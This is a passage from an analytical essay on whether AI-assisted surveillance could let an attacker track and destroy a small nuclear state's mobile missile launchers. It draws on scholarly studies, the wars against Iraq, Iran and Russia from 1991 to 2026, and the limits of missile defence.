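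*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, is more sceptical. He simulated sets of radar satellites and used them to plan attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear force. Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. That estimate may be too high now that small radar satellites cost a few million dollars each, and a large lead in AI might lower the cost further. But MacDonald's main objection is that cheap or existing countermeasures would defeat the system, however much was spent on it.

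Li worked out how several of these countermeasures would perform against 21 moving-target radar satellites:

- **Roadside cover.** On a street with three-storey buildings close to the truck, a satellite could detect it for only about a quarter of the time it was in range. On a road lined with leafy trees, it would have almost no chance.
- **Turning.** When a truck drives at right angles to the radar beam, it is moving neither towards nor away from the satellite, so it disappears from the moving-target radar for 36 to 100 seconds. If this happens at a busy junction, the radar operators may not be able to tell which of the vehicles that reappear is the launcher.
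- **Flat metal panels.** A box of slightly tilted panels around the truck reflects radar away from the satellite. Cutting the echo to a fifth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and cutting it to a fiftieth would raise it to 200.

Li concedes that the attacker could respond with more satellites, so that at least one always had a good angle. That would make buildings and turns much less useful, but it would help little against tunnels or thick rows of trees. Crews could also hide under bridges, or drive in cloudy weather, when the attacker would have to rely on radar instead of optical satellites. The defending state could jam the radar too, but the attacker would then know that something in the area was worth hiding.

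### Moving in the gaps

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew can work out when none will be overhead. In Lieber and Press's scenario for North Korea, the average gap between passes is about half an hour. In that time, a truck could drive up to 20 kilometres and be in a tunnel.

A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) models tracking as a map of the probability that a truck is at each location. When a satellite detects the truck, the probability is concentrated at one point. When a satellite checks a road and finds nothing, the attacker can rule that road out. During a gap in coverage, the probability spreads to every place the truck could have reached. If the crew moves only during gaps and hides in between, the uncertainty grows until the truck is lost, and it stays lost for as long as it can hide. The proposal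 presents these findings as tentative, but the reasoning is sound. A system that watches a road 95 percent of the time could still fail if the crew knows when it isn't watching.

A country has only so many places to hide a missile truck, which limits how uncertain an attacker can be about where the trucks are. If the attacker loses track of all six of the small state's trucks but knows they are somewhere in 30 tunnels, it can attack every tunnel. At three warheads per tunnel, it would need 90, which a large nuclear power can easily spare. The small state therefore needs many hiding places, or some that the attacker has never identified.

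*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk by MacDonald (2023), argued that other scholars had underestimated mobile launchers by assuming that their crews would operate them badly. He concluded that simple changes in how crews operate could make mobile missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. This is probably right for a well-trained force. But China's early missile units could not launch without technicians from the factories, and a new nuclear state's crews may be poorly trained too. They would have to know the orbits of hundreds of satellites, some of them secret, and time their moves between satellite passes, even in a crisis. As the number of satellites grows, the gaps between passes may become too short for a launcher to reach its next hiding place.

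A state could then cover its roads. Pimpale suggests tunnels of metal mesh to block radar, topped with opaque fabric to block cameras, and thinks a state could build these within months. However, the attacker can see where the covered roads are. As the attacker's sensors improve, the defender has to add sealed tunnels and electric trucks that give off no exhaust. The defender ends up with an expensive, fixed network of shelters instead of a cheap force that could go almost anywhere. Even so, a truck somewhere inside 100 kilometres of covered road is much harder to hit than one in a garrison, especially with conventional weapons.

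### Drones, ground sensors and intercepted messages

Long and Green argue that scholars who call mobile weapons almost impossible to find have paid too little attention to American intelligence work in the Cold War. The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 missile in 1985. That July, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such missiles. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them.

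Much of the effort went into intercepting radio messages. Analysts can locate a transmitter by comparing its signal at several receivers, but satellites alone could narrow the location only to an area several kilometres across. Reading the messages could be far more precise. If a convoy regularly reports reaching a place by its code name, analysts can eventually match the name to a spot on the map. After that, a single message reveals the convoy's exact position. Matching names to places takes years of listening, so a new force benefits from having little past behaviour to study.

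Only limited evidence suggests that it worked against mobile missiles. Censors blacked out the two pages of the NSA history that describe the agency's contribution. A Russian officer wrote that the United States had located rail-mobile missiles through their coded radio traffic, but he was repeating Western press reports. The official goal was also much less ambitious than a disarming strike. An attacker with a 75 percent chance of destroying each of six trucks would destroy all six only 18 percent of the time, assuming independent outcomes.

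A state can avoid interception by using buried cables or couriers, as Iraq's missile crews did in 1991. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear state would rely on these methods, because messages would travel slowly, trucks would have to visit fixed meeting points, and an attack could cut the crews off from their leaders. A government that fears a disarming strike more than disobedience by its crews might accept these drawbacks and give the crews advance orders to fire. Crews who must use radio can send very short bursts or keep changing frequency. Fetter and Sankaran add that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for every real one, and use generative AI to produce convincing fake messages.

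Drones can provide the continuous pictures that satellites cannot. In the 1980s the United States spent heavily on a stealthy drone to follow mobile missiles inside the Soviet Union, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended. A later stealth drone, the RQ-170, has flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. Long and Green think such drones could follow launchers in real time over countries with limited air defences, including North Korea and Pakistan. But a drone has to enter the country's airspace, which is risky in peacetime because its discovery could start a crisis that sends the launchers into hiding. It also can't follow a launcher through a tunnel with several exits.

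Ground sensors could watch those exits. The United States dropped the first ones along the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War to detect passing trucks by their sound. Modern ones also detect vibration, heat and magnetism, and can be small enough to pass for rocks. Agents might also hide a tracking device on the launcher itself. Either method could fill the gaps, but someone has to place the devices without being caught. A state with one garrison can search the nearby roads and its six trucks fairly thoroughly. If it finds one device, it will probably change every route and hiding place.

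A spy could reveal things that no sensor detects, such as a list of hiding places or an order to keep one truck away from the others. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, criticises Loss for judging AI as though it worked alone. Agents, drones and human analysts can tell the software where to look, supply pictures to train it, and check what it finds. The criticism is fair, because a tip that a truck is in a certain valley narrows the search from the whole country to a few roads.

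### Telling a launcher from a lorry

Even very accurate software produces many false alarms when its targets are rare. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software mistaking only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one.

A smaller country might have six launchers and 100,000 lorries. If the software recognises 99 percent of launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher, it will flag about six launchers and 100 lorries, so only about 6 percent of the flagged vehicles will be launchers.

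Combining data from several sensors (data fusion) can remove most of these false alarms. Suppose the attacker checks each flagged vehicle with a second, independent sensor that also recognises 99 percent of launchers and mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher. About one false target remains. But both sensors must now recognise each launcher, so the chance of correctly identifying all six falls from 94 to 89 percent. An attacker that needs to destroy every launcher may prefer to rely on one sensor and strike the wrongly flagged lorries as well.

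The small state can also fool both sensors at once, with decoys that look like launchers or disguises that make launchers look like lorries. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union worked in the 1980s on an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, reported that hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and woods had proved effective in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo, especially for long-range mobile missiles. The disguise has to cover behaviour as well as appearance, because a lorry that leaves a missile base with an armed escort will soon be recognised as a launcher.

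AI can also predict where launchers will go. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) compares this to Uber sending cars to where it expects demand. An attacker could similarly send drones to the valleys where launchers are most likely to appear. The institute's later report, *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), describes major powers as increasingly able to destroy moving targets. Prediction works best against crews with habits. If a crew chooses its hiding places at random, the software can learn much less from its past movements, though terrain and roads still limit the crew's choices.

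It is less clear how far an attacker could trust the recognition software. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program that learned to recognise a missile from images taken at an angle. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although the program estimated its success rate at 90 percent. Researchers have found that small changes to an image can fool recognition software. Changes designed to fool one program often fool others, so a defender does not need a copy of the attacker's software. Fetter and Sankaran think Russia or China might help North Korea or Iran fool the software.

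That test took place in 2021 or earlier, and today's systems are far better. Press argues that AI is good at detecting faint patterns in noisy data, so hiding will keep getting harder as the software improves and has more examples to learn from. He is probably right about the trend, but Fetter and Sankaran point out that a small state can keep its best disguises and decoys out of sight until a crisis. The attacker's software would first encounter them when there was no chance to correct its mistakes.

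### Aircraft and small submarine forces

Aircraft are easier to find than trucks because they need runways. Shelters can conceal which aircraft are present, and crews can disperse to civilian airports or straight stretches of road, but an attacker can list nearly all of these places in advance. If the small state has two airfields and ten other usable runways, an attacker that doesn't know where the aircraft are can strike all 12 places. Aircraft survive mainly by taking off before the attack arrives, which requires warning, and they then need somewhere to land.

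Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear weapons to find, but a new navy's first few may be an exception. Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail close to the United States to reach their targets. Long and Green describe how American seabed microphones detected them as they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and attack submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet ones they were trailing. The evidence that tracking worked is much stronger for these submarines than for mobile missiles. Tracking became harder in the 1970s, when longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay near home, protected by their own navy.

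Besides being noisy, a small state's first missile submarine would probably carry short-range missiles and leave from a port that the attacker watches constantly, so the size of the ocean would protect it less. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that searching the American submarines' patrol area once a day would take 10,000 drones flying continuously, even with a magnetic sensor that could detect a submarine five kilometres away. About 100 drones could find a submarine confined to an area 1 percent as large. If the state has only one such submarine, it has no missiles at sea whenever that submarine is in port.

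### The warhead missing from the list

A tiny force is easier to watch completely than a large one. Suppose a state has six launchers, and each is in view half the time, independently of the others. All six would be in view together about one hour in 64, or roughly 11 hours a month. With 50 launchers, this would practically never happen. Kallenborn points out that an attacker may need to know every position only briefly. The small state can prevent this with a simple rule, such as always keeping two launchers hidden.

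The attacker also has to know that there are only six trucks. If there is a seventh, an attack during those 11 hours will fail even though every launcher on the list is in view. Tracking can follow a launcher only after somebody has found it, so it will miss one that has sat in a mine since it left the factory.

Stored warheads are even harder to count, because they are small and rarely need to move. Li recommends that China keep warheads away from launchers and bring them in small, inconspicuous vehicles only when needed. Press lists sensors that might help find them, including satellites that can detect underground facilities, instruments that identify leaking vapours, and ground sensors that can sometimes identify a vehicle's cargo by its radiation. These sensors can reveal a depot or a delivery, but they are much less useful for showing that an ordinary-looking building contains no warheads.

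AI could reduce the uncertainty by searching everything the attacker has collected for signs of another warhead. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an eleventh warhead exists, and that its search would find it 90 percent of the time if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that it exists falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 percent. If the attacker's defences stop nine warheads out of ten, the risk that an overlooked warhead gets through falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

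The result depends heavily on the 90 percent figure, which nobody can check. The search may work well against warheads that left some trace in factory records or phone calls but miss a carefully hidden one, which matters most. If the search had only a 20 percent chance of finding that warhead, finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists from 50 percent to just 44 percent.

A state with a large lead in AI has some ways to make its list of the owner's weapons more reliable. A new nuclear programme has few factories, and an attacker that had watched them since before the first warhead left could count what came out. It could also read the leaders' messages or recruit the officer who keeps the inventory. And it does not have to find a warhead that has no means of delivery, because a bomb in a cellar cannot reach a distant city without a missile, an aircraft or a smuggler. But the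 owner could still retaliate if it hid just one complete weapon and a crew willing to use it.

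## Wartime hunts for missiles and bombers, 1991 to 2026

No state has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, so the closest evidence comes from wars in which one side hunted the other's conventional missile launchers or its bombers. The table compares four of these campaigns.

| | Iraq, 1991 | Iran, June 2025 | Russian bombers, June 2025 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | About 36 mobile launchers | About 360 launchers | Dozens of aircraft on open airfields | Perhaps 400–500 launchers |
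| **Warning** | Months | Little | None | A war eight months earlier |
| **Length** | 43 days | 12 days | One day | 38 days to the ceasefire, then occasional strikes |
| **Attacker's control of the air** | Nearly complete | Won within days | None | Extensive |
| **Evidence of losses** | About 100 claims, but no confirmed kill by aircraft | Israeli claims of a third to two-thirds | Claims of about 40 aircraft hit, against an American estimate of 20 | Estimates of surviving launchers from 20 to 75 percent |

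### Iraq, 1991

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia, mostly from trucks. The American-led coalition made roughly 1,500 strikes on Iraq's missile forces in 43 days, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official study quoted in Frontline's *ss-1 scud*. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces reported about 20 more. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Most or all of the objects the aircraft hit seem to have been decoys, tanker lorries or other vehicles that resembled launchers on radar or infrared.

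*Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a footnoted comparison of air campaigns against missiles by the pseudonymous blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, says that Iraq probably had only about 36 mobile launchers. If so, the coalition had claimed nearly three times as many launchers as existed, which was possible because American intelligence had no accurate count. The blogger also says that the coalition destroyed or neutralised all 64 fixed launch sites it had identified in western Iraq, but a critic quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* said that it had destroyed only 12 of 28.

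Aircrews usually failed to find the launcher in the few minutes after a launch. They saw 42 of the war's 88 or so Scud launches but located the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight of those cases. Iraq fired more than 80 percent of its Scuds at night and often used low cloud as cover. These failures were predictable, because in a prewar test American crews had less than a 50 percent chance of finding a launcher even when they had its exact coordinates.

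Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war and one a day in the last 33, according to GulfLINK (1996), an American military archive. The survey attributed the fall mainly to the danger that coalition aircraft posed on the roads between missile stores and firing areas, rather than to the loss of launchers. The rate rose again in the last two weeks. On 25 February, after more than five weeks of hunting, one Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers.

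The 1991 hunt is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, had called the Scuds militarily irrelevant, and his staff had no plan for finding the mobile ones. CSIS notes that scholars relied heavily on this case for decades, although Long and Green had warned that an attacker would prepare far more thoroughly to hunt nuclear forces.

### Israel against Iran, June 2025

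Israel had prepared for years, and its agents had smuggled armed drones into Iran. Early on 13 June 2025, about 200 fighter aircraft attacked more than 100 targets and killed the commander of Iran's missile forces and several of his deputies, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*. Two days earlier, Iran had said it was ready to answer any attack immediately with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Iran instead responded about six hours after the attack, first with drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) judged that Israel's smuggled drones had probably disabled too many launchers for Iran to carry out its plan. Iran still fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, but only tens in each later wave.

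Israeli aircraft could search for launchers because Iran could not drive them off. Israel had attacked Iran's best Russian-made air defences in 2024, and within a few days of the new war it claimed full control of the air. Its armed drones then stayed over the relevant parts of Iran around the clock and hit some launchers just before they could fire.

Iran kept many launchers in "missile cities", networks of tunnels deep under mountains. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* describes how Israeli aircraft collapsed the tunnel entrances, shutting some launchers inside, then attacked others as they drove out. The aircraft also bombed the engineering vehicles that Iran was using to reopen its launch sites. The strikes made some surviving crews less useful too. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) cites Israeli reports that missile units had to retreat from western to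 central Iran, farther from their targets.

Israel first claimed to have destroyed about 120 launchers, or a third of Iran's force. *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) reports that around 20 June Israel's prime minister put the share at more than half, while military officials estimated two-thirds. All these figures come from Israel, whose statements variously described launchers as destroyed, hit or neutralised. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance is neutralised but may work perfectly once it is dug out.

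Israel could probably have done better against Iran's missiles if they had been its only concern. According to Binnie's *Israeli targeting of Iran’s ballistic missiles raises questions*, Israel did not attack some known missile bases at the start and spent effort on less urgent targets. An attacker facing nuclear missiles would be very unlikely to do that.

### Ukraine against Russian bombers, June 2025

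In the same month, Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian airfields with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in cargo lorries. The operation took 18 months to prepare and did not require control of the air. According to CSIS, the drones successfully targeted 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and experts thought that Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. American officials told Reuters that month that they estimated the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

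The 70 percent figure is high partly because many Russian bombers were already unfit to fly, so each loss was a larger share of the flyable fleet. It also counts damaged aircraft as well as destroyed ones. But even the low estimate is a large loss for a one-day attack with cheap weapons. Aircraft parked in the open were much easier targets than trucks in tunnels, and a small nuclear state with two airfields could lose all its aircraft in the same way.

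Russia's large nuclear arsenal did not prevent this attack on part of its nuclear force, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine was already fighting a major war and was not trying to disarm Russia, whose land-based missiles and submarines were untouched. Losing a few bombers gave Russian leaders no reason to fear that they would soon be unable to retaliate, but a leader whose ten warheads all depended on those aircraft would have had that fear.

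### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. American forces concentrated on the south and Israeli forces on the north, according to CSIS's *Epic Fury* (2026). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed on 7 April, but the fighting never completely stopped, and American forces were still striking Iranian launchers on 30 August.

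The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026, reprinted from the Financial Times) describes how Iranian crews launched missiles and how the attackers found them. A crew could load a missile and enter its flight data inside a tunnel in as little as an hour. It then had to drive out, raise the missile and fire. This could take ten minutes from a prepared site, but crews who stopped in a field or beside a road might need another half hour. Satellites detected the heat from the launch, and the attackers passed the position to drones and jets already overhead. The crew had to hide a truck up to 20 metres long before the aircraft reached it.

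The attackers' drones also monitored about a dozen known underground bases and struck launchers as crews prepared them, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The attackers may have collapsed some entrances to force crews out through the few that remained open, where drones were waiting. Iran hid other launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, but lorries had to bring them new missiles, which gave away some of the hiding places. Kasapoğlu reports in *Between Attrition and Adaptation* that American aircraft followed some launchers back to their stores.

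Iranian missile fire fell quickly. On 4 March, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, said that ballistic missile launches had dropped by 86 percent. Iran fired as many as 165 missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day of the war and seven on 5 March. By 19 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was claiming a fall of 90 percent.

The number of destroyed launchers rose much more slowly. Israel claimed to have destroyed 60 percent in the first week of March and about two-thirds by 12 March. The Express Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, called the number of launchers largely unchanged after a week of intensive strikes. Launches did not stay low either. Over a weekend at the end of March, the Gulf states were hit by some of the heaviest missile attacks since the war began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure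 on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). By then Iran was firing from dozens of silos inside mountain tunnels, which the attackers struggled to destroy before launch, according to South China Morning Post's *Israel estimates 1,000 Iranian missiles still threaten it*.

### How many launchers survived

Three news articles reported American intelligence agencies' assessments of the surviving launchers. CNN published the first, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in early April. The Washington Post published the second on 7 May, and it is also available in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*. The New York Times published the third on 12 May, and the Inquirer reprinted it as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.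 The table compares their figures with Israel's.

| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Launchers remaining | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israeli military | About a third | All launchers not destroyed |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% | Working launchers, leaving out buried ones |
| Early April | US intelligence, via CNN | About half | Intact launchers, possibly including buried ones |
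| 7 May | A US official, via The Washington Post | About 75% | Mobile launchers, compared with before the war |
| 12 May | US intelligence, via The New York Times | About 70% | Mobile launchers still in the field |

Much of the disagreement is about how to count buried launchers. Suppose Iran began the war with 400 launchers, and bombing destroyed 120, trapped 180 underground and left 100 free to fire. An analyst who excluded the trapped launchers would say 25 percent remained, while one who included them would say 70 percent. If Iran then dug out all 180, the first analyst's estimate would also rise to 70 percent, even though Iran had built no new launchers.

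By early May, after a great deal of digging, Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites, and American agencies judged those sites partly or fully usable. The New York Times traces this to American commanders' choice to block the entrances to many sites, with mixed results, instead of destroying them. The commanders had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy every site and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea or China.

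Digging does not fully explain the estimates. The American estimate of about half in April fits neither of the two ways of counting in the example, perhaps because analysts could not tell which buried launchers still worked. The April estimate covered all missile launchers, while the May estimates covered only mobile ones. Iran may also have repaired some launchers and built others. Atashjameh argued after the 2025 war that Iran could replace launchers quickly because it builds them on ordinary commercial lorries. The totals seem to support him. Iran began the 2025 war with about 360 launchers and lost at least 120, if Israel's claims were right. Yet it seems to have begun the 2026 war with 400 to 500, since Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 by 9 March and analysts guessed that 100 to 200 remained.

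The American figures came from anonymous officials, and a Pentagon spokesman called CNN's report "completely wrong". The three reports may also rely on the same few assessments, so they confirm each other less than they seem to. But the officials were contradicting their own government's claims of success, and Iran's continued attacks make their figures more believable than the president's statement that very few launchers were left.

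By November the public estimates were of missiles rather than launchers. Iran had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles and was building about 50 a month, according to a Western assessment described in *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal* (Cregor, 2026). American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500, but had low confidence in that range, according to *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?* (Stephen N R).

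These numbers are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Israel had estimated Iran's prewar stock at about 2,500 missiles, and Iran had since fired at least 2,200. That would leave about 300. Eight months of production at 50 a month would raise the total to only about 700, even if bombing had destroyed none. Either the prewar estimate was much too low, or some of the counts leave out the short-range missiles that Iran fires at its Gulf neighbours. After two wars and many months of close surveillance, Iran's enemies still did not know the size of its missile stock to within a thousand.

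### Suppressing launches and destroying launchers

An attacker suppresses a missile force when it stops the launchers from firing for a time. It destroys a launcher only when that launcher will never fire again. Counting launches measures suppression, because the number fired each day depends both on how many launchers are left and on how often each one fires:

launches per day = usable launchers × launches per launcher per day

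If bombing destroys half the launchers and each of the others fires a fifth as often as before, launches fall by 90 percent. They also fall by 90 percent if bombing destroys only 30 percent of the launchers and each of the remaining 70 percent fires a seventh as often. Hegseth's 90 percent and the intelligence agencies' 70 percent could therefore both be true.

A launcher may fire less often because its tunnel is blocked, its crew is afraid to come out, or no lorry can reach it with another missile. Damaged communications can also limit attacks. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), observed in March 2026 that Iran's attacks had become smaller and less coordinated than in 2025. He attributed this to lost launchers and damaged command networks. Iran may also have been saving missiles for a long war, in which case bombing would explain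 less of the decline.

In an older example, from the Second World War, the Allies bombed 96 elaborate sites that Germany had built in France for launching V-1 flying bombs, and Germany never used more than two of them. Secretaryrofdefenserock, drawing on a US Air Force study by Kipphut, explains that the Germans switched to small, camouflaged sites. In the summer of 1944 they still launched just over 80 weapons a day despite thousands of Allied sorties.

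The record since 2025 supports the conclusion that a strong air force can now destroy many mobile launchers but still cannot destroy nearly all of them. The blogger goes too far in concluding that air power cannot reliably destroy mobile launchers and that better technology has not changed this. In 1991 nobody could confirm that aircraft had destroyed any launcher. Hoffmann calls Israel's 2025 campaign arguably the first to hit launchers from the air on a large scale, and in 2026 the United States and Israel published dozens of videos of their aircraft destroying launchers. If Iran had 400 launchers, even the American estimates from May would allow for 100 to 120 destroyed.

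Suppressing conventional missiles is almost as good for an attacker as destroying them. Each missile that stays in its tunnel is one fewer to intercept that day, and the attacker can return later. But a nuclear missile that stays in its tunnel for a month can still come out and destroy a city.

### What AI contributed

Both attackers had AI for this kind of work before these wars began. The American military's Maven system picks out possible targets in images and other data, and an Israeli system called the Gospel recommends targets to human analysts. In June 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped staff sift through large amounts of intelligence and find important targets in Iran. So AI very probably helped prepare the strikes, but there is much less evidence that it helped find moving launchers.

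This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* says that "AI-assisted targeting analysis" and better satellites and airborne sensors shortened the time between finding a launcher and hitting it. But it attributes this to unnamed security experts and gives no evidence of what the software did. Hoffmann explains the same success without mentioning AI. He credits drones that could fly over Iran almost unopposed, intelligence gathered before the war about bases and routes, and Iran's decision to keep its launchers in a few large bunkers.

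Those advantages alone could explain most of the improvement since 1991. A drone circling above a known tunnel can detect a 20-metre truck driving out without advanced software, and a satellite can detect the heat of a launch without AI. Agents had to smuggle in the drones that disabled launchers on the first night. AI may have made each of these steps faster, for example by flagging vehicles in hours of drone video, but nobody has published a comparison of the hunt with and without it. Attributing any particular share of the destroyed launchers to AI would therefore be a mistake.

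AI also did not give the attackers a reliable count of Iran's launchers and missiles. In April 2026 the American and Israeli militaries were fighting the same war with some of the best surveillance in the world, yet one estimated that about half the launchers were intact and the other that 20 to 25 percent were usable. Much of that gap came from what each chose to include. But American officials still had low confidence in their estimate of Iran's missiles in November, because software can't easily count missiles stored inside mountains.

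### What carries over to a nuclear force

An attacker facing six nuclear missile trucks would need a far higher success rate than any of these campaigns achieved. The table treats each of several claims about Iran as the chance of putting one truck out of action, and assumes that the outcomes are independent.

| Share of launchers out of action | Where the figure comes from | Chance of stopping all six trucks |
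|---|---|---|
| 30% | American estimate, May 2026 | Less than 0.1% |
| 50% | American estimate, April 2026 | 1.6% |
| 67% | Israeli claims, June 2025 and March 2026 | 9% |
| 80% | Upper end of the Israeli estimate, April 2026 | 26% |

To be 95 percent sure of stopping all six, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99 percent against each. The Iranian figures also took days or weeks to achieve, while a disarming strike has to succeed before the first surviving crew can fire.

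The opening hours of each war are therefore a better comparison. In June 2025 Israel had surprise, years of preparation and drones already inside Iran, yet Iran still fired 150 missiles in its first two waves. In 2026 the attackers killed the supreme leader in their first strikes, and Iran still fired as many as 165 missiles at a single country that day. Hoffmann presumes that leaders had approved the plans in advance and authorized small units to carry them out. If a nuclear state gave its crews similar orders, killing its leaders might not prevent retaliation either.

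Many of the methods used against Iran also depended on launchers coming out to fire repeatedly. Each launch revealed a position, and each trip to collect another missile gave the attacker another chance to find the truck. Killing a crew after it had fired once counted as a success for the attacker, but it would be a failure against a nuclear force. No public count separates the Iranian launchers hit before their first shot from those hit afterwards, so nobody outside the two militaries can say how well the hunt would have worked against weapons that need to fire only once.

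Other differences favour the attacker. The United States and Israel had to divide their aircraft among hundreds of launchers, a dozen or more large bases and thousands of other targets. Mauro Gilli, a professor quoted by The Irish Times, points out that as Iran lost launchers, more of the attackers' aircraft could chase each one that remained. A state with only six trucks would face that problem from the start. All the drones that watched a dozen Iranian bases could watch its one garrison. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could also collapse the tunnels, and not just their entrances, without running short of bunker-busting bombs. If all six trucks were still inside, the attacker might not need to hunt for any of them.

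Blocking the tunnels with conventional weapons might also work against such a small force, at least for a while. Iran needed about a month to reopen most of its sites, even with a ceasefire and many crews digging. An attacker that had to watch only two or three entrances could keep bombing the bulldozers until it found a way to destroy what was inside. But this would work only if every weapon was inside when the entrances collapsed, because one truck parked under a bridge would be enough to retaliate.

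Whether a truck is under that bridge depends on warning, and the methods that worked against Iran tend to provide it. Israel spent part of 2024 destroying air defences so that its drones could later fly freely. A nuclear state that saw its radars being destroyed would have good reason to hide its trucks before the main attack. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) says North Korea may now disperse its launchers earlier in a crisis. An attacker could preserve surprise by not destroying the air defences first, but it would then have to find the trucks without drones overhead.

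The attacker would also struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. In 1991 aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers, although Iraq probably had only about 36. In a conventional war, such mistakes waste bombs and embarrass officials, but after a strike on six trucks carrying nuclear weapons, a leader told that all six were burning would have to decide whether to believe it. The attacked country's surviving government might meanwhile be offering to stop fighting if the attacks ended.

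None of these wars tested whether the fear of a surviving nuclear weapon deters an attack. The United States and Israel expected Iran to hit back and attacked anyway, because they could bear the damage from conventional warheads. Kasapoğlu reports that nearly 170 of more than 2,000 Iranian missiles got past the defences in 2026. The attackers kept fighting for weeks under that bombardment, but they probably would not have started if they had expected even one of those 170 missiles to be nuclear.

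## Stopping the warheads that survive

If a disarming strike misses one of the small state's six missile trucks, the attacker can still try to shoot down that truck's missile while its engines are burning, or the warhead while it coasts through space or falls towards its target. An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession, at any of these stages. It concludes that American defences are weak and will probably stay weak for the next 15 years.

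### Soon after launch, in space and near the target

A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. During this boost phase, the missile is easy to detect by its bright exhaust and has not yet released any warheads or decoys. But interceptors have so little time to reach it that those based on land, at sea or in the air usually have to start within about 500 kilometres of where they will hit the missile.

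North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for about 289 seconds, and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170. To protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor would have to reach the Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds of launch. The defender would need the first 45 seconds to detect the missile and work out its course, which leaves 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight. If the launch site were in north-central North Korea, near the Chinese border, even an interceptor flying at five kilometres a second could not reach the missile in time from a safe position at sea. A hit might stop the rocket without destroying the warhead, which could then fall on China, Russia or Canada.

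The defender has 20 to 30 minutes to intercept a warhead in space and may be able to try more than once, but it has to find the warhead among other objects. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and so do discarded rocket parts. The state that launched the warhead can make balloons that resemble it, or hide it inside one of them. The interceptor's sensor detects all these objects as points of light until a few seconds before impact. A nuclear explosion in space could also blind the defender's radars, but a state with only one surviving warhead would have none left to fire.

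American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have such countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles. But North Korea has not demonstrated them on a long-range missile. In June 2024 it announced a test with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests that the test failed. An attacker would still be unwise to assume that a new nuclear state's decoys will fail, even if that state doesn't trust them itself.

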